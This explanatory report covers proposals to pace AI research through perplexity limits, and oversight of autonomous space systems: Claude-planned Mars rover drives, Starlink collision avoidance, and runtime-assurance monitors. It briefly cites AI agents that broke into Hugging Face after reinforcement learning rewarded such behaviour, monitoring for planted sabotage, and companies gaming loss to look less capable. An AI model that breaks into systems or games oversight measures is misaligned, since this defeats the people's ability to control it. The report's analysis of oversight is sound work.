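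Suppose the first agreed limit were a loss of 0.70. A company whose model was approaching that loss would have to stop pretraining until its monitoring met an agreed standard, such as catching 99% of planted sabotage attempts. Both numbers are made up, because OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be. Altman and Brockman also have not said who would check that companies comply or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is too harsh if the monitoring standard is demanding, since a company that couldn't meet it would have to stop. But without an agreed standard, companies could declare their monitoring good enough each time they reached a limit.

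Perplexity has an advantage over the thresholds in existing laws, which count the calculations used in training. Those thresholds become outdated as training gets more efficient, but a threshold based on a model's loss would apply however many calculations the training took. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity much better than computing power for this reason, but is unsure that it is exactly the right measure for pacing.

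### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures, offered to work on shared measures, and agreed that people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But Kaplan had three objections to basing a limit on loss.

The first problem is that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on an internal Anthropic capability index. The difference comes from what OpenAI did after pretraining. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned of this problem almost two years earlier. At the time, governments were writing rules that assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to models that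 reason at length before they answer.

Loss is also easy to game. Each company measures it on its own private code, so an outsider can't compare the results or repeat the test. Under a limit, a company would want its model to look worse than it is. It could raise the loss without making the model much less capable at other tasks, either by choosing test code that is unusually hard to predict or by leaving similar code out of the training data. A common test set held by an outside body would prevent companies from choosing the test code, but they could still leave out training data. Kaplan, unlike OpenAI's two essays, suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

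Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The Hugging Face break-in supports this concern, because OpenAI's reinforcement learning had rewarded similar behaviour. A model with a higher loss could be more dangerous than one with a lower loss if it had undergone much more reinforcement learning.

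Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. The study compared open-weight reasoning models (those anyone can download) built on base models of equal perplexity. Their scores on a general index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

Ivanov concludes that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, and is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because none of the companies in the data was trying to get around a limit. Still, halving the pace would be enough to cancel out the near-doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic. So although Kaplan's objections show that loss can't be the only measure, a limit on it could still be useful, and Pachocki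 proposed combining loss with other measures.

### Where restricted computing power goes

OpenAI's account of research acceleration includes data on what happens when a company restricts one kind of work. In the week after OpenAI tightened security for its Astra models on 7 August 2026, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work it analysed. Computing power for other classes of models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

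These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the computing power to begin with. Out of every 1,000 processors, the change would look like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 254 | 104 | −150 |
| Other models | 746 | 874 | +128 |
| Total | 1,000 | 978 | −22 |

The restriction more than halved the work on the model that worried OpenAI, but total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI researchers said they had found other uses for the computing power. The restriction achieved its aim of keeping a possibly dangerous model in a safer environment, but it would have done very little to slow AI research as a whole.

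This was a single week at one company, and the figures exclude pretraining and other work that was not analysed. Astra's starting level was also unusual, because most Astra-class experiments in the preceding weeks had tested new safety and security measures. A months-long restriction might have a larger effect if the other models were poor substitutes, or a smaller one as researchers adapted.

The episode still gives some support to Kaplan's third objection. If researchers could move most of their computing power to other models within a week, a company that had reached a limit on pretraining would probably shift computing power to reinforcement learning in a similar way. A rule for one model or one kind of training controls only that activity. Slowing research overall would require a rule that covers the company's total computing power or restricts how it uses the freed power.

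OpenAI says that discussions about the pace of progress should cover how companies can best use computing power that is subject to controls. Under the Institute for Progress's definition of pacing, that power would go to safety research and wider use of existing AI. This is difficult because someone has to check how companies use the computing power. Serving customers is fairly easy to tell apart from training, but safety research often uses the same methods as research that makes models more capable, so a company could describe one as the other.

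### Objections and replies

More capable AI might bring faster economic growth and cures for diseases, so slowing research could greatly harm the people who would have benefited. For this reason, Fist and colleagues want pacing to apply only to research that could cause serious and irreversible harm. They add that a government with no plan may do something worse under public pressure after a disaster. Their example is a proposed ban on new AI data centres, which would also stop people from using AI for medicine or for defence against hackers.

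Others may suspect the companies' motives, because most of the proposals come from people who work for the leading AI companies, and rules that these companies help to write could make it harder for newcomers to compete. However, perplexity limits would affect the leaders first, since their models are closest to any new limit, and OpenAI gave its competitors useful information by publishing the figures. It is harder to explain why the companies' actions don't match their words. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that Pachocki published an essay calling for extreme caution three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The companies reply, as they do in the letter, that none of them can slow down alone. This may be true, but a company with no intention of slowing down would say the same, so a binding agreement with outside checks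 would test their sincerity better than another statement.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, prefers a system that relies less on technical standards set by government. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed that private bodies, authorised and supervised by the government, certify developers who choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Private bodies could update their requirements faster than a legislature can, which matters because companies rewrite their own thresholds several times a year. But bodies that compete for clients may be tempted to be lenient, so much would depend on whether the government withdrew authorisation from lax ones. The protection would also give companies little reason to certify a model they use only internally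 for automated research, since it has no customers to misuse it.

Foreign competition is the hardest problem for every pacing proposal. If American companies halved their speed while Chinese companies kept theirs, an eight-month lead would disappear in 16 months. A two-year lead would last four years, which is the reason for the recommendations on chips. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models and would have less to learn if those models improved more slowly. But even a longer lead would eventually run out, so a lasting slowdown would need China's agreement.

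An agreement between the United States and China to slow automated AI research would depend on verification technology that does not yet exist in usable form. Without it, governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or on closing data centres, which might be too drastic for either country to accept. Penalties are also uncertain, because no court could fine either country the way an American court can fine an American company that breaks an agreement. Each country would instead have to deter the other by threatening to resume racing. That threat deters cheating only if the other side discovers it before the cheater gains a decisive lead, and faster automated research leaves less time to do so.

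## A Mars rover that follows routes planned by AI

Controlling the pace of AI research means dealing with systems that can act faster than people respond. Space engineers have faced a similar problem for decades, because a radio signal takes minutes to reach another planet. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover, a car-sized robot that has explored Mars since February 2021, drove routes that an AI model had planned. People approved each route beforehand, and the rover then drove by itself within set limits.

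### Why nobody on Earth can steer the rover

Anthropic's Claude planned the routes. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the commands had to travel 362 million kilometres, which takes about 20 minutes at the speed of light. If the rover's camera shows a hazard, an order from Earth to stop would arrive about 40 minutes later at the earliest, because the picture has to reach Earth first.

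The rover's top speed is 0.1 miles per hour, or about 160 metres per hour, according to TechBriefly (2026). At that speed, it would travel 107 metres before the order arrived. Its usual speed is lower, averaging about 93 metres per hour when it steers itself, according to Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) in *Roving on the Edge*. They work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built and operates Perseverance. The delay also changes as the planets move, from roughly 4 to 24 minutes each way, according to Buntz (2026) in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*.

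| Delay each way | Distance before the rover stops, at its usual speed | At top speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 12 metres | 21 metres |
| 20 minutes | 62 metres | 107 metres |
| 24 minutes | 74 metres | 128 metres |

The rover's driving software typically considers paths within 6 metres, a distance the rover covers in about four minutes. Even when Mars is closest, sending a picture to Earth and getting a reply takes eight minutes. People can therefore never respond in time to a hazard the rover has only just seen, so their oversight has to happen before the drive starts.

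### How Claude planned the December drives

For 28 years, human drivers have planned rover routes by placing waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. A waypoint is a fixed location where the rover starts a new set of instructions. Planning routes this way is slow, and JPL wanted to know whether Claude could do some of the work.

The engineers gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving the rover. Claude then studied pictures of Mars taken from orbit and data on the ground's slope, and identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. Finally, it wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a programming language made for Mars rovers.

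JPL's drivers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. In one place, ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, and the drivers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had. The engineers also ran the commands through a digital twin, a virtual replica of the rover, which checked more than 500,000 variables for problems such as commands that the rover's software could not handle. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

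JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) overstates the AI's role when it says that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". Human drivers changed the route at the corridor, and NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that they also planned the start of the second drive from the rover's own pictures. JPL also says Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners, but Anthropic says Claude lacked the ground-level pictures. A person with only the orbital images might have missed the same ripples, so the correction reveals more about the missing data than about Claude's judgement.

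The engineers estimate that Claude could halve planning time and make drives more consistent. Neither JPL nor Anthropic describes a trial in which people planned the same routes separately, so there is no direct evidence on whether Claude's routes are as safe as human ones. Two successful drives are too few to show this, because both would still go well 81% of the time if one AI plan in ten contained a serious mistake.

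There seem to be no public reports of another AI-planned drive since then. In August 2026, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) still described AI route planning as something NASA was testing.

### What the rover decides by itself

Claude worked only on Earth, and between waypoints the rover relies on its own navigation software, AutoNav, which photographs the terrain and builds a three-dimensional map of hazards. AutoNav assesses about 1,700 possible paths and ranks them by factors such as travel time and roughness, according to Robotics Center (2026). It then runs a slower collision check on the best few, treating the wheels as larger than they are to leave a margin in case the rover slips.

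Gough (2026) reports in *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* that the rover has used AutoNav for about 90% of its driving distance. But Maimone and colleagues' figures up to December 2025 show that it was free to steer around hazards for only 75% of the distance. For another 23%, it followed the path sent from Earth exactly. The 90% figure probably includes drives on which the software assessed the terrain but could not change the route.

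The rover also manages part of its own schedule. People used to fix the time of each activity in advance. Since October 2023, software called On Board Planner has adjusted the schedule to current conditions and to how long activities really take (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). The software has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s* (Aerospace America, 2026).

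Perseverance can also choose some scientific targets. Scientists describe the kind of rock they want, and a program called AEGIS searches the rover's pictures for a match and points an instrument at it. A poor choice wastes a measurement but doesn't endanger the rover, so people have little reason to approve each target.

Claude's plans needed approval before the rover acted on them, while the rover's own software acts on its own within set limits and people audit its choices afterwards. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes a tool that replays a drive with the alternative paths the rover considered, so that drivers can see why it chose the one it did.

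### The limits on a drive

Drivers mark "keep-in zones", and AutoNav may choose paths only inside them. Drivers also mark keep-out zones, mainly because AutoNav detects rocks and steep slopes but not sand.

The rover's tilt is also limited. When Perseverance landed, AutoNav could not take it up slopes steeper than 16 degrees. In 2024 the rover spent two months in terrain too steep or rocky for AutoNav under these settings. Before raising the limit, engineers ran many simulated drives to check that a higher one would be safe. The rover later attempted slopes of more than 20 degrees by itself.

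Another limit concerns slip, which on a straight drive is

$$\text{slip} = \frac{\text{distance the wheels turned} - \text{distance the rover moved}}{\text{distance the wheels turned}}$$

If the wheels turn far enough to cover 10 metres but the rover advances only 4, the slip is 60%. The rover stops when slip exceeds the limit for that drive. On one sandy slope, slip exceeded 94%, and the scientists decided to go elsewhere.

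The rover measures how far it has moved by tracking features of the ground from one picture to the next. This works 99.83% of the time, but in late 2024 the rover reached a 75-metre stretch so featureless that the method failed 34 times. These failures stopped two drives. For the third drive, engineers switched off the usual protection and required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose 20 metres because the rover is designed to free itself even after its wheels have turned that far without moving it forward. The ground was also firm, so the rover was unlikely to sink.

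This is a good way to relax a safety rule. The engineers knew why the rover had stopped and based the new limit on what it could survive. OpenAI's staff had no such explanation when they restarted their tests in July 2026.

At JPL, reviewers must also accept each new version of the rover's driving software before engineers send it to Mars. In 2025, the rover's full-scale test model on Earth was missing some wheel motors, so the team could not finish testing an update on time. The team sent the update anyway but kept the untested driving features switched off.

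### Waiting in a safe state

A parked rover can usually wait as long as people need. Perseverance runs on plutonium, so it doesn't depend on sunlight. When wildfires closed JPL in January 2025, the team suspended operations for twelve days. A year later, IFLScience reports, the rover stayed parked for about a month because the Sun was between Mars and Earth, which made sending commands risky.

Stopping is safe only if the rover can start again. An earlier rover, Spirit, drove into soft sand in 2009 and never got out. The slip limits are meant to stop a rover before it digs itself in.

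Spacecraft also have a more general fallback called safe mode. When the onboard computer detects a serious fault, it suspends scientific work and other non-essential activity, keeps the craft powered, warm and in radio contact, and waits for instructions. NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode in July 2015, ten days before it reached Pluto. A message and its reply took about nine hours, and engineers took three days to restore normal operations, in time for the flyby. If the fault had occurred during the flyby, the probe would have kept moving past Pluto while it waited for engineers, and would have missed observations it could never repeat.

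Perseverance took about seven minutes to get from the top of the Martian atmosphere to the ground, while a signal took about eleven minutes to reach Earth. The landing was over before engineers learned that the descent had begun. A falling spacecraft has no safe state to return to, so the software had to complete the landing. It compared pictures of the ground with a stored map and steered towards a safe spot. People could oversee the landing only by designing and testing the system beforehand.

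### Why the oversight worked

The overseers had plenty of time to check the plans for the December drives, because a parked rover is safe while it waits and a late plan means less driving but does no damage. They also had little to check, since each plan covered a few hundred metres. In the August experiment, by contrast, Anthropic's agents produced 1,601 research methods.

It also helped that Claude's work could affect the rover only through a small set of commands, which people could read and test in a simulator. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could write and run their own programs, so nobody could have simulated everything they might do.

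However, the digital twin can only be as accurate as the information it is given. JPL knows the rover's design in detail but can't be sure how soft the ground is. In autumn 2024, planners expected an easy climb up a slope called Summerland Trail, which was only moderately steep and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The soil turned out to be much looser, and many drives ended early because the rover reached its own limits. The drivers then found a rockier, less slippery way up. A simulation based on the planners' view of the soil would also have predicted an easy climb, however many variables it checked.

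The drivers may be the most vulnerable part of the arrangement. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left JPL's robotic operations team between September 2024 and December 2025, shrinking it by 53%. Because of budget cuts, JPL replaced only 40% of them. A tool that halves planning time would greatly help such a team. But Anthropic also lists less time spent on training among the benefits, and by Bainbridge's argument, drivers who rarely plan routes will get worse at spotting flaws in them.

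### Longer drives and more distant missions

JPL hopes that AI will help rovers drive a kilometre or more at a time. Over some weekends and holidays, Perseverance already drives for several days without new instructions. In one early example, it drove about 510 metres under a three-day plan. NASA says uncertainty and complexity make such a plan harder than three separate ones.

Part of the uncertainty is about where the rover is. A keep-out zone on a map protects the rover only if its estimate of its position on that map is accurate. If the estimate drifted by a hypothetical 2% of the distance driven, it would be off by 2 metres after 100 metres and by 20 metres after a kilometre. The rover could then drive into sand that the drivers had correctly marked as off limits.

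JPL has therefore programmed the rover to compare its pictures with an orbital map and correct its estimate of its position. The processor that does this isn't built to withstand radiation, and engineers found at least 46 unreliable bits in its memory. The rover runs the calculation more than once and accepts a position only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. In the first full test on Mars, in February 2026, a memory error stopped the first attempt, and the next two gave identical results. This check catches random memory errors, but a fault in the map or the program could produce the same wrong answer twice.

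Sand is also a bigger problem on a long drive, because drivers can't see distant ground from the rover's last stop. In *Learning to Drive on Mars*, Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 43,000 of the rover's pictures to predict where its wheels would slip. Given a random patch of good ground and one of bad ground, the model would rank them correctly about 87% of the time. It had few examples of severe slip to learn from, because Perseverance seldom slips badly. They also tried the model on a test rover on Earth, where it ran on a separate, more powerful computer. The model could add a useful warning to AutoNav's checks, but it isn't reliable enough to replace keep-out zones.

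A rover far enough from Earth for signals to be delayed by hours would wait longer for instructions, but it would be no less safe while parked. Waiting is a bigger problem on a short mission. Anthropic suggests that AI could one day help probes explore the oceans beneath the ice of moons such as Europa, where radiation, pressure and cold would shorten a machine's life. A lander whose battery lasted 20 days would lose a twentieth of its mission for every day it waited for people, so its designers would have a strong reason to give it more autonomy.

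## Satellites that manoeuvre without waiting for the ground

A parked rover can wait for instructions, but a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth at more than 7 kilometres a second and can't stop, so it has to change course in time to avoid a collision. In SpaceX's Starlink, a network of more than 10,000 satellites that provides internet access, the satellites do this without waiting for instructions. SpaceX (2026) told its US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), that they made 207,152 manoeuvres to avoid collisions from December 2025 to May 2026, or about one every 76 seconds.

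### How a warning becomes a manoeuvre

Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, described how the system worked in 2023:

1. SpaceX publishes the path it expects each satellite to follow. Every eight hours, a US Space Force squadron compares these paths with its catalogue of objects in orbit and sends back data on everything that will come near.
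2. SpaceX uploads the data to the satellite. The squadron searches a large volume around the path, so the satellite also has data on what it might hit if it moved.
3. About every ten minutes, the satellite's computer recalculates its path for the next 48 hours and estimates the chance of each possible collision.
4. If the chance is too high, the computer tries out other paths until it finds a safe one.
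5. The satellite sends the new plan to the ground at the next opportunity and carries it out, typically within five hours.

Routine adjustments, such as keeping the satellite in its assigned place, follow the same cycle. But the computer locks the plan for the next 12 hours, and only the collision-avoidance software may change it.

Starlink satellites move when the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. The industry standard is 1 in 10,000, about 330 times higher. The low threshold makes sense because an unnecessary manoeuvre uses only a little fuel, whereas a collision can destroy both satellites and scatter debris that threatens others. If each of the 207,152 manoeuvres in the half-year had responded to a risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, together they would have prevented an average of 0.06 collisions. Many of the risks were probably higher, but nearly every manoeuvre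 avoids an object that would have missed the satellite anyway.

SpaceX has also lowered its threshold for manoeuvring over the years, so it is hard to tell from the counts how much more dangerous the orbits have become, as de Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*.

Small risks add up over many manoeuvres. In Pultarova's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (2026), the astronautics professor Hugh Lewis estimates that a risk of about one in a million remains after each manoeuvre, and that Starlink could reach a million manoeuvres by June 2027. The same formula as for the comprehension audits then gives a 63% chance of at least one collision. Lewis's estimate of the remaining risk looks too high, because a satellite that moves to escape a risk of 3 in 10 million should end up with a smaller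 one. If the remaining risk were exactly 3 in 10 million, the chance of a collision would be 26%, which is still high for a system in which every decision looks safe. The estimates are also uncertain, since changes in air drag make paths hard to predict.

### Who can override it

SpaceX told the FCC, in material that Tesmanian reproduces, that its satellites assess risks and plan manoeuvres without human input while people remain "in an oversight role". SpaceX also keeps staff on duty around the clock to coordinate with other operators, who may prefer to move their own satellite. This suggests that people can override the system, but the half-year report doesn't state how often they do. People limit the satellites' autonomy mainly in advance, by choosing the threshold and testing the software.

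Having people approve every manoeuvre in advance would require a lot of staff. At ten minutes per manoeuvre, the 1,138 manoeuvres on an average day would take 190 hours, or 24 eight-hour shifts every day. SpaceX could afford that, but the reviewers would be approving hundreds of manoeuvres that almost never matter, and that kind of work leads reviewers to approve by reflex.

Approval would also take time, which is sometimes short. According to SpaceX's *Stargaze*, another operator's satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from a Starlink satellite in late 2025. Five hours before the encounter, the other operator's satellite changed course without warning, which cut the distance to about 60 metres. SpaceX's tracking system detected the change, and the Starlink satellite responded within an hour. SpaceX says it might not have avoided the danger if a person had needed to approve the response,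 though the company was promoting its tracking system when it said this. An alert engineer could probably have approved one manoeuvre in the remaining four hours, but it would be harder to guarantee this for every satellite at any hour.

The half-year report lists 22 occasions when a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended. In 19, the predictions for the other object were too poor or came too late. In the other three, the website that distributes warnings was down. By SpaceX's account, then, none of the failures came from a bad decision by the software, and a person with the same data would have done no better, so better tracking would have helped more than another approval step.

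### When two automated operators meet

Most operators still decide case by case how to respond to a warning. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management* notes that right-of-way rules like those at sea are only a proposal. Operators often negotiate by phone or email, and a manoeuvre can take several days to arrange.

NASA and SpaceX avoid this with a standing agreement. SpaceX's satellites make all the avoidance manoeuvres, while NASA announces its own manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and keeps to the plan. For other satellites that pass through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX usually agrees that the other operator will act first and that Starlink will move later if a risk remains.

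These arrangements fail if both sides can change course at short notice. Suppose two satellites are due to pass within 50 metres of each other. Each satellite's computer decides to climb 500 metres, which is sensible given its data because the move would be safe if the other satellite stayed on course. Both climb, and they are again due to pass within 50 metres of each other.

Hejduk and colleagues, who include engineers from NASA and SpaceX, designed a way to prevent this. Operators send their planned paths to a shared service that checks them against one another in under a minute. When it finds a dangerous approach, it posts the case on a board, where either operator can claim or refuse responsibility for moving. If one operator claims it, the other should stay on course.

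They first considered a service that would accept only paths free of dangerous approaches. They rejected it because whoever submitted a path last would have had to move, so operators could have avoided work by updating their paths less often. They also rejected a central authority that gives orders, because operators would have had to reveal private details about their satellites and the authority could not have forced anyone to obey. With the board, the agencies that license satellites can check afterwards who claimed, refused or ignored each case.

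NASA tested the idea with Starling, a group of four small satellites. It planned to use approaches too distant to be dangerous, handle any serious ones manually, and give observers switches to stop the experiment. NASA reports that a Starling satellite accepted responsibility for a close approach with a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre by itself.

This shows that the handover can work between two operators who built the system together, but it is weaker evidence about rival networks. SpaceX complains that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither their planned paths nor their contact details, and a board can't coordinate operators who don't use it. SpaceX now offers a similar free service that typically returns results in less than a minute, according to its *Space Safety Platform Documentation*.

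### Runtime assurance

According to Hejduk and colleagues, the Starlink software compares calculated risks with a fixed threshold, so engineers can trace its decisions. A learned controller is harder to check. It is usually a neural network trained on a task through thousands or millions of simulated attempts, and nobody can test it in every situation it might encounter. Mathematical proofs about such networks work only for simple systems over short periods.

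Runtime assurance gets around this by checking what the controller does instead of proving that the controller is safe. It has three parts:

- a complex controller, such as a neural network, which proposes an action
- a monitor, simple enough for engineers to verify, which checks whether the action could lead to the violation of a limit
- a backup controller, also simple and verified, which takes over if it could

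The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a learned controller turns a satellite to point its sensor at targets, but the sensor must stay at least 45° away from the Sun. The satellite is turning towards the Sun at 1° per second, and its wheels can slow the turn by 0.05° per second every second. The controller proposes its next action every two seconds.

Once the backup begins to brake, the satellite turns through another

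$$\frac{\omega^2}{2a} = \frac{1^2}{2 \times 0.05} = 10°$$

where *ω* is the turning speed and *a* is the braking rate. Before accepting another two seconds at the same speed, the monitor therefore subtracts 2° for the turn and 10° for braking from the present angle. If the result is below 45°, it rejects the proposal.

| Time | Angle from the Sun | Closest angle if the monitor accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
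| 0 seconds | 60° | 48° | Accept |
| 2 seconds | 58° | 46° | Accept |
| 4 seconds | 56° | 44° | Reject, and the backup brakes |

The backup stops the satellite at 46°, just outside the forbidden zone. A monitor that waited until the sensor reached 45° would have let it swing on to 35°. The monitor's rule doesn't depend on how the neural network works. It uses only the angle, the speed and the braking rate, so engineers can check it for every combination of those three values that the satellite might encounter.

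This version switches to a different controller. Another, called filtering, changes the proposed command as little as possible. It could slow the turn to 0.5° per second, which cuts the braking distance to 2.5° and lets the sensor point closer to the Sun. Filtering interrupts the mission less than a backup that stops the work by putting the satellite in safe mode, but it is more complex and needs access to the low-level commands that drive the wheels.

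### Testing a learned controller in stages

In October 2026, engineers at the Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit organisation, and their partners published *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026), which combines these checks with testing on the ground. The framework is meant to close what they call the "trust gap", in which operators don't trust learned controllers because the controllers have had too little testing, and won't test them further because they don't trust them.

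The tests become steadily more realistic:

1. The controller runs in a simple simulation, then in a detailed one.
2. It runs on the type of processor that will fly, connected to a simulated satellite.
3. Engineers add real hardware, such as the electronics and wheels that turn the satellite.
4. Robots imitate the satellite's motion in a laboratory, which is most useful for testing cameras and other sensors.
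5. The controller flies in orbit.

The controller's actions at every stage affect what happens next. Traditional tests often replay recorded data, so they can show that the software runs but not where its decisions would lead.

The team tried this on a small satellite whose neural network had to point a sensor within 30° of a target while keeping it at least 45° from the Sun. Before the flight they ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the processor and eight with added hardware. They skipped the laboratory robots because the controller didn't use cameras. In the processor tests, they found an error in how the software calculated its pointing commands and saw that the commands came too quickly for the satellite to settle between them.

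In orbit, the network followed the target until the Sun came too close, then turned the sensor away. After about 1,250 seconds the sensor was pointing more than 30° away from the target, but it kept to the Sun limit. Turning away was right because the network could no longer meet both requirements.

The team also tested a "watchdog", a statistical model that uses signals inside the neural network to predict how well the network will perform. On the flight data, the performance it predicted began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the network lost the target. That could be a useful warning in a mission with people on call. However, the situation resembled the simulations the team had used to build the watchdog, so the flight doesn't show whether it would detect something unfamiliar.

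The simulations that the team compared with the flight matched it closely, but the team ran them afterwards, using the satellite's actual starting position, which is easier than predicting a flight in advance. The framework relies on runtime assurance to enforce limits, but the paper leaves those results to future work. The flight is therefore evidence that this network behaved well, but not that a monitor would have stopped it if it had behaved badly.

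### The "Glass Box" proposal

Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav (2026), in *Glass Box at Orbit*, proposed a broader checker in June 2026. Their example is a small satellite that is in contact with the ground for only 10 minutes of each 96-minute orbit, which leaves it alone for the other 86. Whenever its AI proposes an action, Glass Box checks six limits:

| What it checks | Limit | If the action fails |
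|---|---|---|
| Spare power | At least 0.5 watts | Flag |
| Temperature | Between −20 °C and 70 °C | Block |
| Chance of collision | Below 1 in 10,000 | Block |
| Battery charge | Above 20% | Block |
| Radiation | Below a set rate of memory errors | Flag |
| The AI's uncertainty | Below a set level | Flag |

Glass Box approves an action that passes every check. If it flags an action, it substitutes a safe default and requests priority transmission of a report to the ground. If it blocks an action, it cancels the command and can put the satellite in safe mode. Seven further rules cover sequences of events. One requires the satellite to report any flagged problem within two orbits.

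In the paper's worked example, the AI submits a request to search images for wildfires three minutes before the satellite enters the Earth's shadow. The solar panels supply 4.20 watts, the satellite already uses 3.70, and the search needs another 0.52. That would leave the satellite 0.02 watts short, so Glass Box flags the request and delays it by six minutes, when the panels are supposed to produce more than 4.5 watts.

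But six minutes later the satellite would be three minutes into the shadow, with no solar power. Even in sunlight, the search would need 4.72 watts to pass the check. These mistakes are in an illustration and don't undermine the idea, but a checker that scheduled work this way would be relying on a wrong forecast, even though the limit it enforced was right.

Glass Box attaches an "explainability score" to every approved action to help people on the ground understand the decision. The score adds up the weights of the checks that the action passed, so an action that passed all of them always scores 1. The score doesn't show why the AI chose that action over another. The log of individual measurements would be more useful to an investigator.

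Barma and colleagues used software to check that their rules are logically consistent, and showed that the checking time grows in proportion to the number of rules. They have not reported tests on a satellite or its hardware. Glass Box is a design with some mathematical analysis, at a much earlier stage than the controller that Hobbs and colleagues flew.

### What a checker cannot catch

A monitor can enforce a limit perfectly even if the limit is wrong. If sunlight damages a sensor pointed within 50° of the Sun, a rule that keeps it at least 45° away still allows damage. Setting a limit also means choosing how much risk to accept. Glass Box would allow a manoeuvre with a 1 in 100,000 chance of collision, which is 33 times SpaceX's threshold.

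Faulty measurements are just as dangerous. Suppose the satellite in the earlier example is turning at 1° per second, but its instrument reports half that. The monitor then calculates that the satellite needs only 2.5° to stop, so it lets the turn continue until the sensor is 48° from the Sun. The satellite stops at 38°, well inside the forbidden zone. The same thing can happen if a worn wheel brakes more weakly than the monitor's calculation allows for. A second instrument of a different type could reveal the error, but only if the monitor doesn't depend on the same faulty data as the controller. Industrial plants keep their safety systems separate for similar reasons.

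A checker also can't enforce a limit that nobody wrote. The satellite might avoid the Sun while turning its antenna away from Earth, or obey every limit and photograph the wrong place. A checker that only approves or blocks proposals may not help if the AI fails to propose a manoeuvre the satellite needs. To cover that case, the monitor has to watch the satellite's situation as well as the AI's commands, and the backup must be able to act without being asked.

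### Who answers for an automated satellite

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. Article VI requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of these activities by the appropriate State, but the treaty doesn't define which State that is. *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a study by a working group of the International Institute of Space Law, reports that most legal scholars think it is at least the State with jurisdiction over the satellite. The study is not a formal position of the institute. Article VIII gives jurisdiction and control to the State that registers the satellite, which for Starlink is the United States.

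The working group argues that automated collision avoidance is a national activity, just as operating the satellite is. A country therefore can't escape its duty to supervise by pointing out that software made the decision. It is less clear whether the duty also covers a company that only develops the AI on Earth.

The 1972 Liability Convention sets out when "launching States" must pay for damage caused by their satellites. A country counts as a launching State if it launches a satellite or arranges the launch, or if the launch takes place from its territory or launch site. If the satellite damages something on the ground or hits an aircraft in flight, the launching State must pay even if nobody was at fault. If it hits another satellite, the launching State pays only if the damage was its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible.

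### Why fault is hard to prove

Suppose a French satellite with a learned controller moves to avoid debris and hits a Japanese satellite. Before the manoeuvre, the controller estimated the chance of this collision at 1 in 100,000. Japan says the manoeuvre was reckless because the risk was far above the level at which Starlink satellites move. France answers that the risk was a tenth of the threshold many operators use. The convention doesn't settle the dispute because it contains no standard of care, which would define how careful an operator has to be.

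In the law review article *Autonomizing Outer Space*, Li (2025) explains that the negotiators left this out on purpose, because collisions seemed unlikely at the time and arguing over a standard would have delayed the treaty. Li argues that AI makes the gap much more serious. A learned system's decisions can be unpredictable and hard to interpret, and if several AI systems contributed to a collision, it may be unclear which one went wrong. A country might also argue that it breached no duty because the satellite acted by itself.

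Part of this argument assumes that the AI keeps learning in orbit. According to Hobbs and colleagues, current controllers typically learn on the ground and then stay fixed, so they respond to the same data in the same way every time. Investigators with good records could therefore replay the decision to see what the controller did, though this might not show whether a careful operator would have allowed it.

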